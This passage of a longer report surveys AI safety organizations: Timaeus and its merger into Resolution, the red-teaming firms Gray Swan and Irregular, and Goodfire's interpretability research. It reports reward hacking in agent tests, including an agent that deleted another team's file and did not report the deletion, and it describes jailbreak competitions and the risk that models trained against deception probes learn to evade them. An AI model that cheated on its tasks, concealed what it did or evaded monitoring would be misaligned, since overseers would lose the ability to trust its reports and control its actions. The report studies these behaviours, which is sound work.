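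Donors gave $80,680, about an eighth of the request. Because it had so little money and its other research had produced new results, Timaeus went straight to the last project, which it worked on with the UK AI Security Institute under the name "singular psychometrics". Two models may get the same test score, one because it has memorized the material and the other because it can solve the problems. The team hoped to tell them apart using the learning coefficient. A second project with the institute used the theory to calculate how far anyone could compress a model, since a smaller file is easier to steal.

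Two grants recommended by Open Philanthropy rescued Timaeus in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records their total as $1,557,000. In its review of the year, Timaeus reported that it had grown from four people and an initial budget of $145,000 to eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. The two grants equalled more than 60% of that sum. A Timaeus hiring notice listed pay of $70,000 to $140,000 for new jobs. Murfet gave up his tenured post early in 2025 to direct the research full-time.

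Hoogland published a final account of the Manifund proposal in August 2026. Timaeus never published singular psychometrics, because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas. Some of the rest went into a paper on compression, which the AI Security Institute funded. Timaeus did not build a backdoor detector, but someone else succeeded with a closely related measure. It dropped the jailbreaking project and studied related questions in other work. The work on deceptive alignment became a position paper and then a method that targets biases in the models developers use to score answers during training. The method was presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

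Timaeus therefore completed none of the four projects as described. The shortage of money explains part of this, and most basic research changes course. But the understanding-based evaluation, a goal since the launch, still did not exist nearly three years later. Timaeus did much better on the scientific part of its founding plan than on the other part, turning the science into tests that a developer could use.

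### The merger into Resolution

In January 2026 Timaeus was still advertising for engineers and scientists. By mid-June its leaders had helped launch a much larger nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later the nonprofit changed its name to Resolution, because a startup that checks software by mathematical proof had taken the name Sequent a month earlier. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the new name refers partly to the "resolution of singularities", a technique used in Watanabe's theory to rewrite a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse.

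Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him as founders. According to MATS's page *Alex Holness-Tofts*, he ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, the institute's £30 million programme. The other founders, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Timaeus's original core team, is not a founder of Resolution.

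The founders want stronger reasons for confidence in an AI system than tests can provide, and want them before anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They do not expect any single theory to supply this, so they plan to pursue several at once, with AI systems doing much of the mathematics and many of the experiments. One is singular learning theory, and another is scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The founders think the two complement each other, because singular learning theory might show when and how to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

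They also explained why Timaeus could not carry on as it was. In their view, no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies train their most advanced models. A small organization would struggle to pay for the computing power and engineering that automated research requires, or for the strong security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. The founders considered joining an AI company but decided to stay outside, partly because they might find that alignment is very hard and "might need to yell" about it.

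Within six weeks of the first conversation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) agreed to fund the plan. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. The total is about a hundred times what the same grantmaker gave Timaeus in January 2025. Resolution has no other funder so far, so it depends on a single donor even more than Timaeus did.

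Timaeus lost its independence in the merger, but its research continued. Resolution's research directors report to Irving and have considerable freedom over their subjects and teams. Work on singular learning theory now has far more money, but must compete with other approaches within Resolution. If the theory turns out to be a dead end, Resolution can move people to something else, which would have been much harder for a group of eight that had built everything on one theory.

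The scale is a disadvantage for newcomers. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and acknowledges that it may take experienced researchers away from other groups. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Timaeus started with a recent MATS participant, a doctoral student and several research assistants, some of whom might not have met that standard in 2023.

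Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports an early result from Resolution, where one researcher directed a team of AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, and Resolution has already used the proof to extend parts of singular learning theory. The computing cost about $135,000, nearly as much as the grant Timaeus started with.

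## Gray Swan and Irregular: companies that sell AI security testing

Gray Swan and Irregular attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and their customers include the developers of the most advanced models. Both had paying customers early on. Gray Swan was working for OpenAI and Anthropic within four months of its 2024 launch, and Irregular already had millions of dollars in annual revenue when it came out of secrecy in 2025. By contrast, Timaeus relied on grants throughout, METR refuses money from developers of the most advanced models, and Apollo Research spent more than two years as a charity project before raising money for a product.

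Security specialists call this work red teaming. A red teamer may try a "jailbreak", which gets a model to break its rules, or a "prompt injection", which hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

### Attack research becomes a business

Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. In 2023 they and Andy Zou, a doctoral student, were among the researchers who showed that a program could automatically find ways past language models' safeguards. Attacks developed on one model often worked on others. Developers could not rely on blocking known jailbreaks one at a time, because a program could keep producing new ones.

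The three researchers co-founded Gray Swan, which announced its launch on July 16, 2024. Gray Swan (2024) said that its leaders also included founders of the Center for AI Safety. It planned to sell tools to businesses that use AI, and it had two products ready, Shade and Cygnet. Shade repeatedly tested a customer's AI system against an expanding set of attacks. Cygnet was a language model based on Meta's Llama 3 and altered to resist attacks, and anyone could try it free on the web.

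Gray Swan is a for-profit company. It did not describe itself as a public benefit corporation at its launch or when it raised money in 2026. The size of its first funding is unclear. In 2026 it named Magarac Venture Partners as an existing investor but did not say how much Magarac had invested.

A dispute over conflicts of interest began within days. Dan Hendrycks had co-founded both Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required audits of some AI developers. On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024) suggested that Hendrycks might profit from the bill because Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supplying the data those audits would need.

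Gray Swan (2024) replied on July 25 that it had no position on the bill and was "not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". Hendrycks gave up all his shares to avoid the appearance of a financial conflict and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. California's governor vetoed the bill that September. Gray Swan has since moved closer to compliance auditing than its 2024 statement suggested it would. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers in regulated fields documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors", although supplying evidence to auditors is different from auditing.

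### Thousands of paid attackers

After its launch, Gray Swan built much of its business on human red teams, although the announcement had promoted Shade as going "beyond what human red teams can offer". According to *Gray Swan AI*, its sponsor profile on Informa Connect, the company began by red teaming for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This work led it to build the Arena, a website where members of the public compete to attack AI models. Registration for the first championship, with $40,000 in prizes, opened in August 2024.

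Participants in Gray Swan's competitions do not know which company's model they are attacking. Gray Swan pays prizes for successful attacks and records them, then uses the records to write tests and to train the models behind its products. Developers fix the weaknesses that each competition exposes, so a fixed list of attacks soon becomes too easy a test and new competitions are needed.

The method is also cheap. By December 2026, Gray Swan had paid a little over $1 million in prizes and collected 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. One contestant, a software engineer named Bettridge, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. He told Forbes that he had never fully supported AI and sometimes found it funny to watch a model fail.

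In the Hazard Hunt of November 16–27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Their attacks succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Even a 0.3% success rate matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 230 messages. The average competitor sent more than 1,200 messages, spread over several models.

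Only 1,179 competitors, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The rates therefore depend heavily on who takes part. They are good for comparing models within one competition, but a lower rate in the next could just mean that fewer experts entered.

### Back to business customers

On May 28, 2026, Gray Swan announced a $40 million Series A led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. Link (2026) reported in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company had more than 20 customers, both AI developers and other large companies. Gray Swan planned to spend the money on sales, closer work with AI developers and hiring.

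Gray Swan still sells Shade, and its other main product is now Cygnal, which monitors AI systems as they run and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. The company has shifted its emphasis from offering a safer model to protecting whatever model the customer already uses. One of its new investors, Snowflake Ventures, belongs to the data company Snowflake, which has built Cygnal's protection into its own platform.

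Gray Swan has mostly kept to the plan in its founding document, which was to sell security to businesses. At its launch, it did not describe the work for AI developers that gave it both the Arena and a reputation that it could use to sell its services. Its investors stressed that developers mention Gray Swan in their "system cards", the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In May 2026, Gray Swan counted 11 recent system cards that mentioned it.

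### A public test of cheating

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a free public record of how models perform on 17 sets of safety tests. Most public information about model safety comes from the models' developers, and Gray Swan wanted to offer an outside source.

One set of tests measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

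| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Given the margin of error, Opus 5.5's score could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because a model must cheat in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%.

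Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly, the way Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's shutdown experiment, but they can examine the results, which Gray Swan publishes for each model.

### Kolter's two positions

OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test, and Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI appointed him to its board on August 8, 2024, about three weeks after Gray Swan's launch (OpenAI, 2024). He now chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which the foundation says oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Gray Swan calls him its chief scientist.

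The committee's judgement became more important in 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter helps enforce that promise while his own company, Gray Swan, sells services to OpenAI, which benefits from favourable test results. The committee also appears to be the one that will receive the full findings of Transluce, another outside assessor of OpenAI's models.

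The main public responses to concerns about conflicts of interest are disclosure and self-funding. OpenAI mentioned Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it appointed him, and Kolter lists both positions on his website. Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Self-funding is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI bought its ranking, but it does not resolve Kolter's personal conflict of interest. To resolve that, he would have to stay out of Gray Swan's decisions about OpenAI's models and the committee's discussions of Gray Swan's work. Hendrycks gave up his shares over an arguably less direct conflict, since he would have profited only if the bill had passed and customers had then bought Gray Swan's tools to comply with it.

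The results show no clear sign of favouritism. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, and OpenAI also came first in the Arena in November. Bias would be difficult to arrange in the Arena because thousands of strangers attack the models without knowing which company made them. The cheating test is less protected against bias because Gray Swan's own staff write the scenarios.

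### Irregular

Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded Irregular in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Irregular is better known for testing how much damage a model could do by hacking, while Gray Swan mostly tests whether people can make a model misbehave. According to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, Irregular's tests range from getting past antivirus software to attacks that a model carries out on its own.

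The company's name appeared in accounts of other companies' models before it sought publicity. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, OpenAI listed the outsiders who had tested early versions of its o3 model. Pattern Labs had tested the model's hacking skills: avoiding detection, attacking a simulated network and exploiting software flaws. METR tested how well the model could act on its own, and Apollo tested it for scheming. The British and American governments' AI institutes also took part.

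On September 17, 2025, Irregular (2025) announced its new name and $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz, also invested. The $80 million combined a seed round and a Series A, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source close to the deal who put the company's value at $450 million.

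Irregular had worked largely out of public view until then, so this announcement is the closest thing it has to a founding document. Irregular planned to test advanced models under realistic attack and to define security standards for releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) adds that the money was for defensive systems, testing infrastructure and security tools. Lahav expected AI systems to do much of their business with each other, which would "break the security stack along multiple points".

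Irregular's business seems to have changed little since. In September 2026 the company database Startupim still showed $80 million in total funding, with 51 to 200 employees. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and government agencies as clients. Irregular's results are much less publicly documented than Gray Swan's because most of its work is for clients.

### Paid by the companies they test

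The best argument for taking developers' money is that it brings early access to models and current problems to work on. Pattern Labs tested o3 before its public release. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* argues that working inside AI companies lets Irregular see threats before others do. Sequoia has a stake in saying so, but the Arena supports the point. It grew out of work for developers and now supplies new attacks for public tests. Sales can also fund research that no customer ordered, and Gray Swan says its sales fund the tracker this way.

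Paid testers may be less independent because they want to be hired again. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some outside testers but that payment did not depend on what they found. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but a tester may still worry about the next contract, and a developer can still decide which private results to publish. On its sales page, Gray Swan promises developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and such findings are easier to sell when they are flattering. Like Apollo, Gray Swan also sells protection against the dangers it reports, so it has a reason to alarm other customers.

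Gray Swan's public results are some evidence that it does not soften its findings for companies it works with. It is developing 12 more sets of tests with Nvidia, yet it reported that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases when they had 15 attempts. It also reported that the model that cheated most was made by Google DeepMind, another company it has worked for. But outsiders cannot inspect Gray Swan's or Irregular's private reports, and public results cannot show whether a tester softened a private one.

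AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September 2026, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gray Swan and Irregular would struggle to meet the first condition with their largest customers. Whether they meet the second depends on how much of their revenue comes from each developer, which neither has disclosed in its funding announcements.

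## Goodfire: interpretability funded by venture capital

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, studies the inner workings of AI models and uses what it finds to change how they behave, whereas Gray Swan and Irregular test models from the outside. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024 as a public benefit corporation. By February 2026 it had announced $207 million from investors, compared with $120 million for the main rounds of Gray Swan and Irregular combined. By then, Goodfire had also retired its first product, and one of its researchers had challenged the theory behind it.

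### Recruiting software and a DeepMind team

Ho had founded RippleMatch, which uses AI to match job seekers with employers, and Balsam had been its founding engineer. McGrath had started the interpretability team at DeepMind. For months the new company worked in a windowless room at South Park Commons, which also invested in it.

Goodfire's founding document is the announcement of its $7 million seed round on August 15, 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Juniper Ventures, which later invested in Apollo, took part. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) wrote that the company would let developers see what happens inside their models and control the output precisely, which would spare them some expensive retraining and a lot of trial and error with prompts.

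Unlike Apollo and Timaeus, which had started from the danger of deceptive AI, Goodfire started from a business problem. It cited a survey in which 44% of business leaders had suffered at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour, and mentioned only at the end that greater transparency and control would help to reduce catastrophic risks.

In the announcement, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher who had left OpenAI, described a "critical gap" between research and practical use and called Goodfire's team the best one to close it. He later joined the company.

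### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers and passes the result on. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, and in 2024 most researchers blamed superposition, the mixing of concepts within the numbers, which Apollo had also studied. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It converts the list into a longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero at any one time.

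Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the company built one for Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters:

1. Researchers ran a large collection of real chatbot conversations through the model and recorded the running list at layer 19.
2. They trained the autoencoder to turn each recording into feature strengths and back again. Training penalized it for errors in the reconstruction and for the total strength of the features, which pushed most of them to zero.
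3. They showed Anthropic's Claude examples of text that activated each feature, both weakly and strongly, and asked what the examples had in common. The answer became the feature's label.
4. They checked each label by having a model use it to tell text that activated the feature from text that did not.

Suppose the running list has only two numbers, 3.4 and 3.7, and the autoencoder has three features. The autoencoder calculates a strength for each feature and replaces any negative strength with zero.

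| Feature | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3.4 − 4 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Sport | 3.7 − 4 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Sensitive information | (0.6 × 3.4) + (0.8 × 3.7) = 5 | 5 |

Only one feature is active, so a researcher can tell that the model is dealing with sensitive information. To translate back, the autoencoder multiplies the feature's strength by the same two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 3 and 4. These differ from the original numbers by 0.4 and −0.3, the part the autoencoder failed to capture.

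Now suppose the researcher raises the feature by 60%, from 5 to 8, and changes nothing else. The feature now translates back to 4.8 and 6.4. Adding the uncaptured part gives 5.2 and 6.1, and the model runs its remaining layers on these numbers instead of 3.4 and 3.7.

Bissell (2025), who works at Goodfire, demonstrated an adjustment of about this size in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal it. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. He clicked on the word "confidential" in the conversation, found a feature for sensitive information and raised it by about 60%, and the model then refused. One refusal is not enough to judge how reliable the method is, but the feature gave Bissell something more specific to adjust than the wording of a prompt.

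### Ember and its limits

Goodfire released a free chat interface for Llama 3 8B in September 2024. Its first product for developers, Ember, followed in December and extended the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Users could search for features, change them, save the altered model and see which features their own data activated. Apollo was among the first users. Goodfire also built a simple classifier that used three features, "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", to sort financial text by sentiment, and it was right 75% of the time.

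The same controls could make a model more dangerous, since a user who can strengthen refusals can also weaken them. Before the release, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content and let safety researchers apply for access to them.

Goodfire had reported from the start that some features changed the model's behaviour reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Several features also often responded to the same kind of text. The training penalty allows this because it is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. Raising one of these features was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing it often meant suppressing several.

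Users also found that a small adjustment had no effect and a large one produced gibberish. Balsam later explained why on a podcast, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Models often arrange related concepts along curves, such as the days of the week on a circle. Adjusting the model in a straight line from Monday to Friday moves it near the centre of the circle, where there is no day. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the halfway point is only about 22% as far from the centre as the days are. Goodfire now gets better results by following the curve.

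Autoencoders also had a simpler competitor, the probe, a small classifier that researchers train directly on a model's internal activity to detect one thing. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire employees, mentions that probes sometimes did better than autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

Goodfire retired the chat interface and the Ember service in February 2026, 14 months after Ember launched. Ember had at least one serious commercial user, the Japanese company Rakuten, which used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in chatbot conversations in several languages. Goodfire released its autoencoders for anyone to download, so researchers could keep using them after the service closed.

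### The $50 million and $150 million rounds

Goodfire raised its Series A in April 2025, less than a year after it was founded. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic also invested. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the money was for research and developing Ember with customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

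Goodfire announced the $150 million Series B on February 5, 2026. B Capital led the round, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as is usual, the investors bought 12% of the company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* named two main uses for the company's platform: designing models and extracting scientific knowledge from them.

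Ember's successor is Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's model. It costs $1,000 a month, which initially covered five to ten experiments a week. Balsam said Goodfire was not making significant money on these subscriptions. Goodfire also does projects for large organizations, and these can cost millions of dollars. Silico is close to the tool for debugging models that Goodfire promised in 2024, although it relies on much more than autoencoders.

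### Learning biology from a model

When Goodfire announced its seed funding, McGrath had already helped extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and teach them to a grandmaster. Goodfire hoped to do the same with models that predict things about biology or materials better than experts can, though the announcement did not mention science.

One of Goodfire's first partners was the Arc Institute, a research organization whose model Evo 2 was trained on the genomes of many species. Evo 2 predicts the next piece of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Goodfire's researchers suspected that a model could not do this well without learning how species are related, because related species share much of their DNA. In August 2025 they reported finding the tree of life represented in Evo 2's internal activity.

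Biologists already knew the tree of life, so this was mainly a test of the method. In January 2026, Goodfire reported a more ambitious result, a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease that it found by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente. Goodfire called it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering this kind of model. The medical value of the biomarkers will depend on how well they work in new patients, which doctors still have to establish.

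Goodfire has also used interpretability to improve scientific models. It gave a model that designs materials feedback from the model's own internal activity. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that this produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties.

This work is only loosely related to AI safety, but it brings in customers who need to understand their models. Researchers can also check an explanation of a biological model against nature, which is harder to do for a chatbot.

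### Splitting the parameters

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents, but not how the model calculates it. Goodfire quoted one of its researchers as saying that such methods reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset, and not so much the computations". Larger autoencoders do not solve this, because they divide the same activity into finer features.

In parameter decomposition, researchers split a network's parameters into simpler components that add up to the original network. They look for a split in which the network needs only a few components to process each input.

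For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two outputs, 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*. Both outputs depend on both inputs, so it is hard to say what the layer does. But it is the sum of two simpler components:

- The first adds the inputs and doubles the result, so both of its outputs are 2*a* + 2*b*.
- The second compares the inputs, and its outputs are *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*.

When the inputs are equal, the second component produces only zeros, so a researcher can delete it without changing the result. When the inputs are opposites, such as 1 and −1, the same is true of the first component. The layer does two separate jobs, and which one matters depends on the input.

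The work began at Apollo Research, and several of the researchers moved to Goodfire with it. Apollo had split tiny artificial networks into mostly separate mechanisms, but only after a lot of tuning. Goodfire's latest version works on a real language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3 8B. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the components were highly interpretable and that researchers could edit the model's parameters by hand to change how it works.

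This version is called adversarial because it searches for cases where its own explanations fail. If an explanation treats most components as irrelevant to a sentence, removing any combination of those components should leave the model's answer about the same. The training method looks for the combination whose removal changes the answer most.

The method also handles attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, which researchers have struggled to explain with autoencoders. In a later test, Goodfire removed a language model's ability to use German but left its Dutch intact. The two languages are closely related, so the result is fairly good evidence that the components correspond to real divisions inside the model.

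### Choosing what a model learns

The most ambitious part of Goodfire's current plan is to use interpretability while a model is still learning, which McGrath calls "intentional design". In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he compares ordinary training to guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again.

He gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire can break down the change that each text would make to the model into labelled features, including some that nobody would have thought of, such as a preference for sentences beginning with "So". A developer could then keep the improvement in arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Eventually, another AI system with a set of written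 principles might make this choice for every piece of training data.

Blocking the pirate features fails because the data still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says that some methods avoid this by working with the training process, but that so far they can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

Goodfire's main result is a method that halved a language model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations, then rewarded the model for answers in which the probe found fewer. On one project, Goodfire found that this approach cost about 90 times less per correction than using another language model as a judge.

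By mid-2026 Goodfire was also predicting what a dataset would teach a model before training began. It tested this on models from Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and models. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved most of what the training was meant to achieve. Balsam said the team compared removing bad examples with changing the rewards, and found that both methods had roughly the same benefits and did about the same damage elsewhere.

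Many safety researchers are wary of training on such signals, a practice some call "the most forbidden technique". A probe that detects deception is useful because the model hasn't been trained to evade it. If developers train the model to satisfy the probe, it may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the probe cannot detect. In the second case, developers would lose their warning and might think they had solved the problem.

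McGrath agrees that simple versions fail in this way. In the hallucination experiment, the probe read a copy of the model that training did not change, so the model could increase its reward only by changing its answers, not by rearranging its internal activity. The method kept working over billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

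That is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write false answers that look true to the frozen copy. Hallucination is also an easier case than deliberate deception. Balsam acknowledged that results in this area are mixed and that a probe might keep working after one kind of training but not after a longer or harsher one. He mainly argued that developers cannot align a model without shaping its training, so they should study these methods rather than ban them.

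Amodei has proposed keeping interpretability as a final test of a trained model, which would be less useful if developers had already trained the model against it. McGrath proposes using tools that need little compute during training and reserving different, slower ones for the test. He admits that this is hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that learned to evade one could evade the others too. Until somebody tests whether this happens, it is safer not to use these methods to train the most advanced models. McGrath also says they would need extensive testing first.

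### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026 Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay that questioned the reason for using sparse autoencoders. He had helped create the standard evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks he and his colleagues misinterpreted this neuron, and that it was responding to a V shape found in both.

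Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the several things a neuron responds to are usually related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" but is what "diy" stands for.

He made ordinary improvements to the old image model's design, without changing its size or training data, and the share of last-layer neurons he could easily interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. For Qwen3-32B, a language model anyone can download, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

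In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model. Some of the difference between that and the 90% figure comes from better tools and newer models, and some comes from how researchers define a single job. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is preliminary and depends on that definition.

A second Goodfire post supported him with a different kind of evidence. When researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons matter little for any particular word, so researchers have far fewer to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

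Chris Potts of Stanford was less impressed and considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how millions of them together produce an answer.

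If Cammarata is right, neurons mostly lack the tangling that Goodfire built its first product to undo. But the product read the running list between layers, which has no neurons of its own, so his findings do not show that researchers can read that list directly. Balsam expects to need a different tool for each part of a model: neurons where they are readable, parameter decomposition for attention, and a successor to the sparse autoencoder for the running list. Goodfire has kept its founding document's commitment to making models understandable and editable, but has largely given up its original method.

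### Who benefits from a better understanding?

An old objection to interpretability is that it helps people build stronger AI. Goodfire is more open to this objection than most because it advertises stronger AI as a benefit. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn more from less data. At a one-day internal event, one team removed half the parameters of some models without hurting their performance, which would make them cheaper to run. Another team used the same tools for safety, building classifiers to detect dangerous uses of biological models.

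McGrath answers that Goodfire is not trying to build superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and that its scientific aims require neither. Since other companies are racing ahead, he wants alignment methods to keep up. Balsam has gone further and said that developers would ideally build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while. Both answers concern Goodfire's own intentions, not what its customers and readers might do with its methods, and Goodfire says it has published nearly all of its research.

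Another worry is that investors may favor the work that sells best, even if other work would reduce risk more. As a public benefit corporation, Goodfire can put safety ahead of profit, but its funding announcements do not describe any safeguard like Apollo's mission seats. But a charity would have struggled to raise $207 million for this work so quickly, and experiments on the largest models are expensive. The money has also paid for basic research with no immediate customer, such as parameter decomposition, which Apollo stopped pursuing.

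In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. At $5 billion, the 12% that investors had bought for $150 million in February would have been worth about $600 million.

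Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz invited readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. The refusal suggests that Goodfire did not want only a quick return, but a company that expected to be worth much more later would also have refused. Independence at least lets Goodfire work with OpenAI's competitors and publish what it learns.

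In November Goodfire also became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, although one of its own investors, Anthropic, is among OpenAI's main rivals.

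## Transluce: two academics build public tools for examining AI

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that trains AI systems to examine other AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it on October 23, 2024, four months after Goodfire's founding. Both started with tools for looking inside language models, but Goodfire planned to sell its tools and Transluce to give its own away. By late 2026 Transluce was also testing how chatbots treat users in a mental health crisis and tracking AI agents on the public internet.

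### Why a nonprofit?

Steinhardt, the chief executive, is a professor of statistics and computer science at UC Berkeley and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early list of research questions. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, was a research scientist at MIT. She had studied biological neural networks before artificial ones, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*, and had already founded two nonprofits. Neil Chowdhury, also on the founding team, had worked on safety at OpenAI.

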